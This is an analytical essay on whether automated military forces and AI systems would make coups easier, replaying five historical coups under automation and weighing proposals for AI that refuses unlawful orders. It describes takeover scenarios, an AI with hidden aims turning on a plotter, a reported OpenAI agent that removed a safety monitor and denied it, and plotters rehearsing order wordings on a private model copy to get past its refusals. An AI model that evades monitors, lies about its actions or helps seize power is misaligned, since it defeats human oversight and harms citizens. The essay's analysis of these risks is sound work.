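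US policy favours faster automation. In June 2026 President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Each service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months after the announcement, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the project (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

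The creation of a new headquarters leaves open how many decisions machines will make without people. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition, so it is hard to tell from official statements whether a system helps soldiers or replaces them.

### The people behind the machines

Robots need people to repair them, supply them and authorise their use, and any of these people could refuse. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues more broadly that military AI depends on well-organised institutions, and that armies which adopt it will probably need more formal procedures, possibly to the point that administration becomes unmanageable. If so, automation may do less to reduce the number of people a plotter needs than to change who they are.

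Forethought would answer that AI could eventually do the repairs and administration too. That may be right in the long run, but until then, perhaps for a long time, a few specialists could stop a coup. Davidson thinks the people who buy the army's AI and set up its software would be better placed than field commanders to change whom it obeys. Their refusal to help plotters would be a form of elite defection. But a plotter could replace or bribe a few dozen specialists more easily than a whole army.

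Davidson himself doubts that an AI company could secretly control an army's machines. He says real armies will use hundreds of AI systems to control hundreds of kinds of equipment, rather than identical robots running one model. Contractors and security staff would also check the designs, so a hidden group might find it impossible to control every system. This would be less of an obstacle for a president, who could openly demand loyal systems and have the whole government work on them.

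### Rival suppliers and rival AI

Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage a coup. He says this is because manufacturers need the army's soldiers to operate the weapons, and because several companies would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, but several companies would still have to conspire if the army bought its AI from multiple developers, as Forethought recommends. The developers' systems could also monitor each other.

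This safeguard works only if the suppliers are independent. If they all use one developer's AI to design their products, that developer could compromise every system. Having several suppliers would also do little to stop a president who required the same singular loyalty from each of them. And if Davidson is right about the inactive 90%, the machines without secret loyalties would have to act against the others, even if most suppliers' machines were free of them.

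Defenders would have AI too, and Forethought accepts that different groups could keep each other in check if everyone had equally powerful systems. Davidson replies that a good model is no substitute for control of the army's robots or a ministry's legal powers. Parliament's AI could warn that the president was planning a coup, but it could not load itself onto the president's drones. This reply is convincing if the army has already automated, but before then the warning might come early enough for parliament to block the purchase of the robots.

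A plotter would also have to trust the AI. In the forum discussion of the 2025 report *AI-enabled coups*, one participant notes that a coup leader could not easily use people to supervise the AI, because most people would oppose the coup. If the AI had hidden aims, the leader might seize power and then lose it to the AI. Some plotters would hesitate for this reason, much as officers hesitate when they are unsure of their allies. Others might wrongly believe that their AI was loyal and go ahead.

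### Policing a city

Machines might take a ministry long before they could control a city. Ukraine's robots are a poor guide to controlling a city, because carrying ammunition to a trench is very different from finding a strike committee in a block of flats. Duck of Minerva argues that a regime with enough money, foreign aid and technology might survive even if people eventually rise up against surveillance and terror.

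Davidson expects a president with a robot army to use as little force as possible, to look legitimate. Drones would make protesters go home without shooting most of them, and the president would dismiss or jail people who refused to cooperate. This could work against a crowd but would work less well against a strike, because drones cannot easily make an engineer do good work.

### Deployment in a crisis

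Forethought expects armies to be cautious about weapons that need no soldiers, but thinks a crisis could overcome that caution. A government that feared defeat might dismiss the danger of a coup as theoretical. During a pandemic or political unrest, leaders could also use emergency powers to install AI in civilian agencies with little oversight.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that competition will lead commanders to replace human operators with AI, which is faster and potentially cheaper. It suggests that each country might be safer if it insisted that its adversaries keep people in control, and raises the question of whether military AI can leave room for human disobedience.

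Ukraine's experience partly supports the concern about speed. Within about a year, ground robots went from experimental to essential for its brigades. But these were mostly supply vehicles, which an army can introduce quickly without removing its soldiers' ability to refuse orders.

### Losing leverage without a coup

Hadshar later gave robot armies a smaller role. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she said she mainly imagined softer methods, such as turning public opinion against opponents and making deals with other powerful groups. Elections would continue, but biased AI systems would help parties choose the candidates, and a small group of oligarchs would make the important decisions. The government would get its revenue from AI companies and no longer depend on its citizens' work or taxes.

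She also said she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving. Hadshar accepts that AI may never become powerful enough and that existing institutions may manage to share out the gains.

The strongest objection she discusses is that almost everyone, including most people who are powerful today, would lose from such an outcome and so has good reason to prevent it. She replies that change may come too fast for institutions to respond, that people may not notice what is happening, and that AI profits could buy off many of the current elite. Her reply is more persuasive for the gradual route than for a sudden coup, because a slow loss of leverage might never give soldiers and officials the clear moment to refuse that an open coup does.

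## Each attempt replayed with automated forces

Automation would have favoured different sides in different coups. Machines that obeyed the lawful command would probably have ended the coups in Berlin and Algiers sooner, but in Seoul they would have obeyed President Yoon. In Madrid, the result would have depended on how the machines verified who spoke for the king.

These are judgements about events that never happened, made under two alternative assumptions. In the first, both sides have the robots, drones and office software of late 2026, which still need people to run them. In the second, machines do all the work of soldiers, police, officials and other workers. In either case, the plotters would have planned differently, probably by targeting whoever controlled the machines.

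### What machines can do in late 2026

Driving to a target is the easiest part. In *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, Mukhina (2026) describes a robot that drove itself almost 20 kilometres along a route soldiers had scanned beforehand, while the crew watched for mines and drones. City streets are easier to map than a battlefield, and driverless taxis were already moving through London in the spring, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026).

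Holding a target is harder. Deccan Herald's *The killer robots are changing the battlefields* reports that most of Ukraine's ground robots last about 24 hours before their batteries die or the enemy destroys them. One armed robot reportedly held a front-line position for 45 days, but it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, according to Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*. Robots in a capital might face less fire, but they would still need charging. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* reports that Ukraine still relies on soldiers to clear buildings in towns.

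Most ground robots also have a remote operator, so RAND does not expect them to drastically reduce the number of soldiers. But in CEPA's *Ukraine’s Drone War Comes Down to Earth*, a Ukrainian corps commander estimates that robots could cut the need for front-line infantry by up to 30% within the year. If the same cut applied to the 5,000 men who occupied Berlin, Lüttwitz would still have needed 3,500.

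In the table, "probably" means that machines could have done the task if someone they obeyed had ordered it.

| Attempt | Who refused | What they withheld | Judgement: late 2026 | Judgement: full automation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berlin | Army commanders | Defence of the government quarter | Possibly | Probably |
| Berlin | Ministry officials | Administration | Partly | Probably |
| Berlin | Strikers | Trains, power, water and telephones | Probably not | Probably |
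| Algiers | The navy and the commanders in Oran and Kabylia | Control of the rest of Algeria | Probably not | Probably |
| Algiers | Pilots | Aircraft | Probably not | Probably |
| Algiers | Conscripts | Garrisons, transport and messages | In small part | Probably |
| Rome, 1970 | The Carabinieri, if they did withdraw | Weapons, patrols and arrests | Probably not | Probably |
| Madrid | Captains general and their staffs | Troops in the streets | Partly | Probably |
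| Madrid | The king | His authority | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| Madrid | Tejero | Armada's access to the deputies | Probably not | Probably |
| Seoul | Airspace officers | Clearance for the helicopters | Possibly | Probably |
| Seoul | Intelligence and police chiefs | Tracking politicians | Probably | Probably |
| Seoul | Special forces | Removal of the members of parliament | Probably not | Probably |

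### Berlin

Today's office software could have drafted Kapp's decrees, but it could not have given him access to the ministries' systems. Brecht would presumably have taken the passwords, as he took the metal stamps in 1920. Software would have helped even less against the strike. Power stations and railways need far fewer workers now, but they still need people to repair them, and those people would be part of a national strike.

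Fully automated forces would have removed both obstacles if they had obeyed Kapp, but he held no office that entitled him to command them. According to Mährle, Lüttwitz had lost his command on 10 March, so the machines would have stopped obeying him if somebody had updated their list of commanders in the two days before the march.

Nearly all of Noske's senior commanders refused to fire on Ehrhardt's men, but machines under his control would have fired when the men advanced. Even the armed robots of 2026 might have been enough, because Noske needed to hold only one small area for one night and could have done so with a few loyal operators. The putsch might then have ended before Kapp reached the Chancellery, but it would have taken the battle that the commanders were trying to avoid.

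Automation would also have weakened the unions. A government with automated railways could have ignored their demands for reform after Kapp fell.

### Algiers

The generals held Algiers but needed to control the whole country, and the robots of late 2026 could not have garrisoned it for them. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes a robot that took 12 hours to rescue a wounded soldier from about 12 kilometres away, while Oran is some 400 kilometres from Algiers by road. Machines could not have replaced the pilots either, because military transport planes still have crews.

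Robots might have done some of the work of the conscripts who slowed transport. In one Ukrainian regiment, robots handle up to 90% of deliveries, according to Bidochko, but these trips mostly cover the last few miles to the front. In a brigade with its own robot battalion, combat makes up only 2% of the robots' tasks.

With full automation, the outcome would have depended on which commander the machines obeyed. Challe and the other three generals had no command in 1961, so they could not have given any machine a valid order. But Major Saint Marc lawfully commanded the regiment that took Algiers, because he was standing in for its colonel. If its machines had obeyed him without requiring confirmation from a higher command, they would have taken the city just as the paratroopers did. In Constantine, General Gouraud changed sides more than once, and machines under his command would have followed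 his orders each time.

Machines that checked orders with General Gambiez, the commander-in-chief, would have stayed in barracks. The plotters' best move would then have been to capture Gambiez first and force him to give the order. They did lock him up on the first night. Paris could have cancelled his authority, but only if it was still in contact with the machines.

Obedient robots would not have solved Challe's supply problem, because they would also have needed fuel or electricity. A blockade might still have defeated him unless the politicians in Paris had given way first.

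### Rome

Rome is the least certain case, because nobody has established that the Carabinieri withdrew. If they did, the robots of 2026 could not have replaced them. A few armed robots might have guarded the television studios, but they could not have gone into homes to arrest the politicians on Borghese's list.

Fully automated Carabinieri could have made the arrests, but they would not have obeyed Borghese, who had no official post. They would have taken orders from their commander and, above him, the defence minister, Mario Tanassi, who had known about the plot since August. Borghese would probably have learned that he had no force before he called anyone out. He could have succeeded only by winning over someone who controlled the machines, which is simpler than collecting promises from officers in several cities.

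General de Lorenzo was in a much stronger position in 1964 because he commanded the Carabinieri. If machines had replaced his men, he would not have needed to wonder whether his forces would make the arrests planned in Piano Solo. The Socialists he may have been trying to frighten would have had no reason to doubt it either.

### Madrid

The troops that Milans put on the streets of Valencia were mostly for show. Robots could have served some of that purpose in other cities, because they can stand at a junction for a night. But they would have needed operators, and the captains general would still have had to order them onto the streets.

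Full automation would have helped the plotters most in Valladolid. General Campano, the lawful commander there, could have sent out machines without consulting the three officers who apparently talked him out of joining Milans. Automation would have done less to stop the captains general from waiting for each other, since each would still have feared ending up on the losing side.

The government would have been better off if General Gabeiras, the army's chief of staff, had controlled every machine directly, because he could have cleared the streets of Valencia with a single order. But if he had been one of the plotters, the same design would have given them control of the whole army.

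Tejero refused to let Armada speak to the deputies because he objected to Armada's proposed cabinet. Machines might also have avoided this problem. Under Milans's command, they would at least have let Armada into the chamber, and none would have climbed out of the windows the next morning, as some of Tejero's guards did. But the robots of 2026 could not have captured the building without people like Tejero.

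### Checking the king's word

No machine could have given the plotters the king's consent, but they mainly needed commanders to believe that he had consented. In 1981 a general who doubted this could telephone the palace. A phone call would be a poor check today, because software can imitate a voice.

A machine could instead require a digital signature. The king would have a device that stored a secret key, a long number, and used it to produce a code for each order. Every machine would hold a matching public key and use it to check that the code came from the king's device and that nobody had altered the order. Without that code, the machines would not have acted on Milans's word.

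The signature would not show who was holding the device or whether the king was acting freely. Armada would have had even more reason to get into the palace, so Fernández Campo's success in keeping him out would have mattered at least as much as it did in 1981. The hardliners who later regretted leaving the king free would probably have made detaining him their first priority.

An order with a genuine signature can also support a coup. If Alfonso XIII had signed an order supporting the 1923 coup, it would have passed a signature check.

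The designers would also have had to decide whether the king's signature was enough. Spain's constitution puts the government in charge of defence too, and nearly all the ministers were hostages that night. Forethought recommends that orders to military AI pass through several officials, or need approval from several senior ones, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. In Madrid this would have blocked false orders from Armada. It might also have left the machines idle because no minister was free to sign, but this would have mattered less because the government mostly wanted its garrisons to stay in barracks. The same rule could have brought down the government in Berlin, which needed forces to fight for it.

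### Seoul

The special forces never cleared the chamber of South Korea's National Assembly, and the robots of 2026 could not have done it either. Most ground robots have wheels or tracks, so the furniture that staff piled against the doors would have stopped many of them. The robots would also have had to drag out 190 members of parliament without killing them, which is very different from firing at a trench.

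Other refusals would have been easier to get around. Software can track a phone if someone gives it access to the network's data, so one willing technician could have replaced the intelligence and police chiefs who did not help find politicians. An automated system might also have cleared the helicopters at 10:48 instead of 11:31, but only if the army had already automated such decisions. Armies have military reasons to automate them. Ukrainian officers told interviewers that robots let units coordinate directly instead of waiting for approval from above, according to Bidochko. But when an army removes approvals to save time, it also removes chances for someone to delay an unlawful order.

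Fully automated forces would probably have given Yoon control of the Assembly before the members could vote, because they would not have driven slowly or stopped to eat noodles, as some soldiers did. He could also have prepared better, because machines would not have objected to the plan or leaked it. Kim Yong-hyun had asked at his confirmation hearing whether the military would even follow a martial law order, and automated forces would have followed it.

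A link to the lawful command would not have protected the Assembly, because Yoon was the lawful commander. Requiring several signatures would not have helped either if they all came from the executive, since the defence minister and the army chief of staff were both carrying out his plan. The rule would also have had to require approval from someone outside the executive, such as a judge or the Assembly's speaker.

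### Ten regiments, some of them machines

The ten-regiment example shows how far a single automated regiment could change the outcome. Each number is how many other regiments must join before that one does. This coup stops at two:

0, 0, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

Now suppose that one of the regiments waiting for three consists of machines that obey the plotters. It no longer waits for anyone, so its threshold falls to 0:

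0, 0, 0, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

Three regiments move at once, so the other regiment that was waiting for three joins them, and the rest follow until all ten have joined. The plotters would get the same result by automating any of the eight hesitant regiments, because they lack only a third regiment.

Automation can also stop a coup that would have succeeded. With these thresholds, all ten regiments join:

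0, 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

If the third regiment consists of machines that never join, the next commander sees only two regiments in revolt and stays in barracks, so the coup stops there. But the government has to automate a regiment that would have joined early. Six regiments still rebel if the machines replace the one waiting for six others, and nine rebel if they replace the last one.

The model leaves out several things that matter more with machines:

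- **Fighting.** Regiments in the model either join or stay out. Machines loyal to the government might attack the rebels, as Noske hoped his soldiers would.
- **Position.** Every regiment counts the same. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening, so one automated regiment in the capital might be worth several elsewhere.
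- **Shared control.** Human regiments decide one at a time. If all the automated ones have the same software, one order or one successful hack could move them together.
- **What joining means.** When a human regiment joins, other commanders learn that its officers think the coup will win. When machines join, they learn only who controls the machines, and some may be less impressed.

Machines that followed their instructions exactly would also never act a little early or late, as people sometimes do. A partly automated army might therefore be more sensitive to small changes than a human one.

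### From mutinous officers to lawful commanders

Automated forces that only the lawful command could control would protect a government from officers like Lüttwitz and Challe, who had no right to give their orders. They would make a coup easier for someone who already held that command, as Yoon did, or de Lorenzo on a smaller scale. In Munich in March 1920, control of these forces would have passed legally to Kahr's government once the state parliament had elected him premier.

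Officials and soldiers can recognise that an order is wrong even when it comes from someone with the authority to give it. In 2025 Forethought wrote that existing military AI was designed only to follow instructions, and that its human operators were responsible for keeping it within the law. Davidson expects presidents to defend this arrangement. In a scenario he described on the AXRP podcast, a head of state argues that drones have never checked whether an order was legal, so a new robot army need not do so either.

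The historical record gives some idea of the trade-off. Coups from below have been more common than self-coups. Powell and Thyne's list has 457 attempted coups from below, while Goldsmith's has 147 attempted self-coups over a longer period. A design that stopped coups from below would have prevented a great many. If about 80% of self-coups succeed, only about 29 of those 147 failed, so machines could not have helped many more of them succeed.

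This comparison makes automation look safer than it is for an advanced democracy, because most of those attempts took place in countries with weaker institutions. Davidson told AXRP that mature democracies have recently looked much more vulnerable to takeovers by their own leaders than to military coups, and gave Hungary and Venezuela as examples of leaders removing the limits on their power. The figures also leave out presidents who never tried because they expected the army to refuse. Automation would remove that deterrent, so the number of attempts could rise.

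Governments would also lose a source of warnings like the one that exposed Tejero's first plot in 1978. Plotters who need soldiers have to approach people who may talk. A president with an automated army might have to approach only the few specialists who maintain it, or no one if the president alone already controlled the machines.

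## Whether machines can be made to refuse unlawful orders

Replacing soldiers with machines removes the possibility of refusal only if the machines obey every order. Some AI developers and legal scholars want to build machines that refuse unlawful orders. Their proposals are detailed, but the developers admit that their models may not always behave as intended.

### What the machine should judge

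Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude's Constitution*, a published description of how they should behave. In it, Askell and Carlsmith share Forethought's concern that AI could replace the people who might refuse to help seize power. They therefore want Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks.

Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude must never help with the most severe and flagrant attempts to seize power. In other cases, it should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. Kapp's putsch fails all three tests. The change of government in Munich the same week is harder to judge, because an AI system drafting orders for the new premier would have seen a lawful vote in the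 state parliament and might not have known that officers had pushed out the previous government.

OpenAI's rules are more general. The current version of the Model Spec, its public rulebook for its models, dates from 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) finds in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the company left its "red lines" unchanged. As worded in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), they rule out using the models for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes". That would probably cover tracking politicians for arrest, as Yoon's defence minister wanted. But OpenAI does not train its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society. OpenAI argues in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that this would make it a judge of morality on a very broad scale.

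O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to their superiors only within the law, and should refuse to violate core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Earlier scholars imagined translating a few legal rules into computer code, but O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because current models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts.

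Legality is a clearer standard than legitimacy, but a takeover can be legal. Brecht recalled that most ministerial officials served the chancellors of 1932 and 1933 because the constitutional president had appointed them, and a law-following machine might have done the same. Askell and Carlsmith try to address this problem by asking Claude to value checks on power even where the law does not require them. This gives more discretion to the system and to the unelected company that trains it.

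Forethought's rules for military AI depend less on the machine's judgement than Anthropic's do. Forethought wants the systems to follow the law and refuse to assist coups, but it also wants armies to buy them from several suppliers and divide command, so that no one person controls enough force for a coup. Divided command could still work if the systems' judgement was poor. It may also be easier to apply to weapons than Anthropic's rules, which cover the general-access Claude models and do not fully fit some specialised ones.

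### Minutes to decide

If Yoon had ordered a machine to clear South Korea's National Assembly, it would have had a few minutes to determine whether the order was lawful, while the Constitutional Court took four months to rule on his conduct.

A machine could have refused the order without deciding everything the court decided. A rule against removing members of parliament to stop a vote would have been enough, whether or not martial law was valid. Designers could write a short list of such acts, including closing a court or arresting its judges to prevent a ruling, and make machines refuse them no matter who gave the order.

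Most of the orders that night looked more ordinary, though, such as clearing a flight, guarding a gate or finding a telephone. A plotter could divide a coup into tasks like these and tell each machine as little as Tejero told most of his Civil Guards. Machines that shared their orders might detect the coup sooner than soldiers in separate vehicles, unless the plotter controlled the network.

Deception could also make machines refuse lawful orders. Askell and Carlsmith warn that Claude often lacks context, cannot always check what people tell it, and may face deception designed to provoke a harmful intervention. A plotter might use a forged court ruling to make the government's own machines stop defending it.

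### Two people giving orders

Armada's plan in 1981 relied on commanders mistaking his wishes for the king's. Designers would have to decide in advance what a machine does when people make conflicting claims to authority. Each simple rule would have helped the wrong side, or failed to help the right one, in at least one of these cases.

| Rule when claims conflict | Where it would have worked | Where it would have failed |
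| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | Most Spanish garrisons in 1981, which the government wanted in barracks | Berlin, where Noske needed forces to fight |
| Obey whoever held authority before the dispute | Berlin and Algiers | Seoul, where that was Yoon |
| Obey parliament | Seoul, once the Assembly had voted | Madrid, where the deputies were hostages |

AI companies have leaned towards making inaction their models' fallback. In its 2025 rulebook, OpenAI told models to default to inaction when two top-ranking rules conflict, and Mowshowitz finds the chain of command fundamentally unchanged in the new version. Askell and Carlsmith likewise point out that refusing never breaks Claude's absolute bans, which restrict Claude's own actions and don't require it to stop anyone else.

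This is sensible for a chatbot, but in an automated army it could let a few disloyal machines take the capital while the rest stood idle, as Davidson fears.

The essay *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* criticises Anthropic for leaving Claude's expected behaviour "extremely unclear" when the people in charge of it are illegitimate. When Claude disagrees with Anthropic, it may do no more than object, but this limit does not apply if it has strong reason to believe that a mercenary group has stolen it. That distinction could be hard to apply in a coup, because each side would accuse the other of taking control of the army illegitimately.

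### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A state may not want to buy a machine that can refuse orders. The closest real test so far is a 2026 dispute over the terms on which the US military could use Claude.

According to the appeals court's account, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred the military from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. It refused on 26 February.

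On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The courts have disagreed about this. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic and called its designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI 2026) stresses that her ruling still lets the Pentagon reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but not use other powers to punish the company for refusing.

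On 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled the other way in a parallel challenge, by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had ample support for treating Claude as a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

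Anthropic, not Claude, did the refusing in this dispute. The company rejected a contract term, and its two bans applied even to legal uses. A machine that refused only unlawful orders could therefore comply with an "any lawful use" clause, at least on paper. The argument would then be about who decides what is lawful. The Pentagon can fairly argue on democratic grounds that a private company should not decide this, but by the same reasoning a president planning a self-coup would judge the legality of his own orders.

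The dispute suggests that refusal is fragile if it depends on one supplier's terms, since even the ruling in Anthropic's favour lets the government buy elsewhere. This complicates Forethought's case for buying from several suppliers, which makes it harder for any one of them to control the army secretly but also lets a government choose the most obedient machines. A law like the one O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind, requiring government systems from any supplier to refuse illegal orders, would avoid that problem if it were enforced.

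### When refusing is dangerous

Noske's generals endangered the German republic in 1920 by refusing to defend it, and machines that refuse orders too readily could pose the same danger to a government. The essay *Open problems with Claude's constitution* argues more broadly that Anthropic concentrates on the dangers of centralised power and largely dismisses the dangers of a state too weak to act.

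A machine that can defy its superiors for good reasons might also defy them for bad ones. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Armed machines that behaved this way would threaten any government, lawful or not.

The companies let their models refuse orders but not resist human oversight. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to raise concerns or decline a task rather than take drastic action alone, and not to undermine legitimate human oversight even when it is confident it is right. OpenAI's new rules require its models to support correction and shutdown. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, compares Anthropic's approach to conscientious objection, which people normally reserve for those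 with genuine moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors.

An army can jail a soldier who refuses an order, but a machine that accepts correction, unlike a soldier, can have its refusals removed by whoever controls its training and then be sent back into service. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as its main reason for limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people. But a robot army commanded by Yoon would also have been under human control. Forethought's idea of requiring several people to approve an order would therefore have to cover changes to the software as well.

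### Knowing and doing

Askell and Carlsmith warn that Claude might not always behave as its constitution describes. According to Constantin, OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and is testing new ways to train them.

*Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* calls for more evidence on whether and how the constitution has improved Claude's apparent alignment with Anthropic's intentions. Knowing the law is not enough to make a model refuse unlawful orders, because it could pass an exam on constitutional law and still help to arrest members of parliament.

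A plotter could also try to mislead a model by describing a coup as an exercise. Under OpenAI's new rules, which address part of this danger, models should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise. A plotter could use that exception by giving the model such an instruction.

A direct test of the rules on power grabs would give models pieces of a plan to seize power, including some that look innocent, and vary whether the orders came from a usurper or a lawful president. It would also have to count how often the models refused lawful orders, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

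### Copies and soldiers

Suppose a plan needs ten soldiers to obey, and each has a 30% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If ten identical machines each have the same 30% chance of refusing but always make the same decision, the chance that at least one refuses is only 30%.

Identical machines are safer than soldiers when a plotter needs only one to obey. If each of ten soldiers independently has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one obeys is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. For ten identical machines, which all decide alike, it is 10%. Making every machine refuse reliably would therefore give better protection than soldiers do, but one shared flaw could remove all of it. Askell and Carlsmith accept that Claude's errors can repeat across many conversations.

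Copies of the same model can respond differently, because their answers vary with chance and with what each copy has seen. Soldiers' decisions can depend on each other's, as in Spain in 1981, when the captains general waited for one another to act.

If machines imitated each other, one failure could also spread. In the ten-regiment example, nine automated regiments that each joined after seeing one other do so would all follow a single rebel:

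0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1

Using models from different developers should make their mistakes less alike, provided that the machines do not then learn from each other's behaviour.

Plotters could also rehearse their orders on a private copy of the army's model, which could not warn anyone if it refused, whereas a person might inform on them. They could try thousands of wordings until one worked, then send it to every machine at once.
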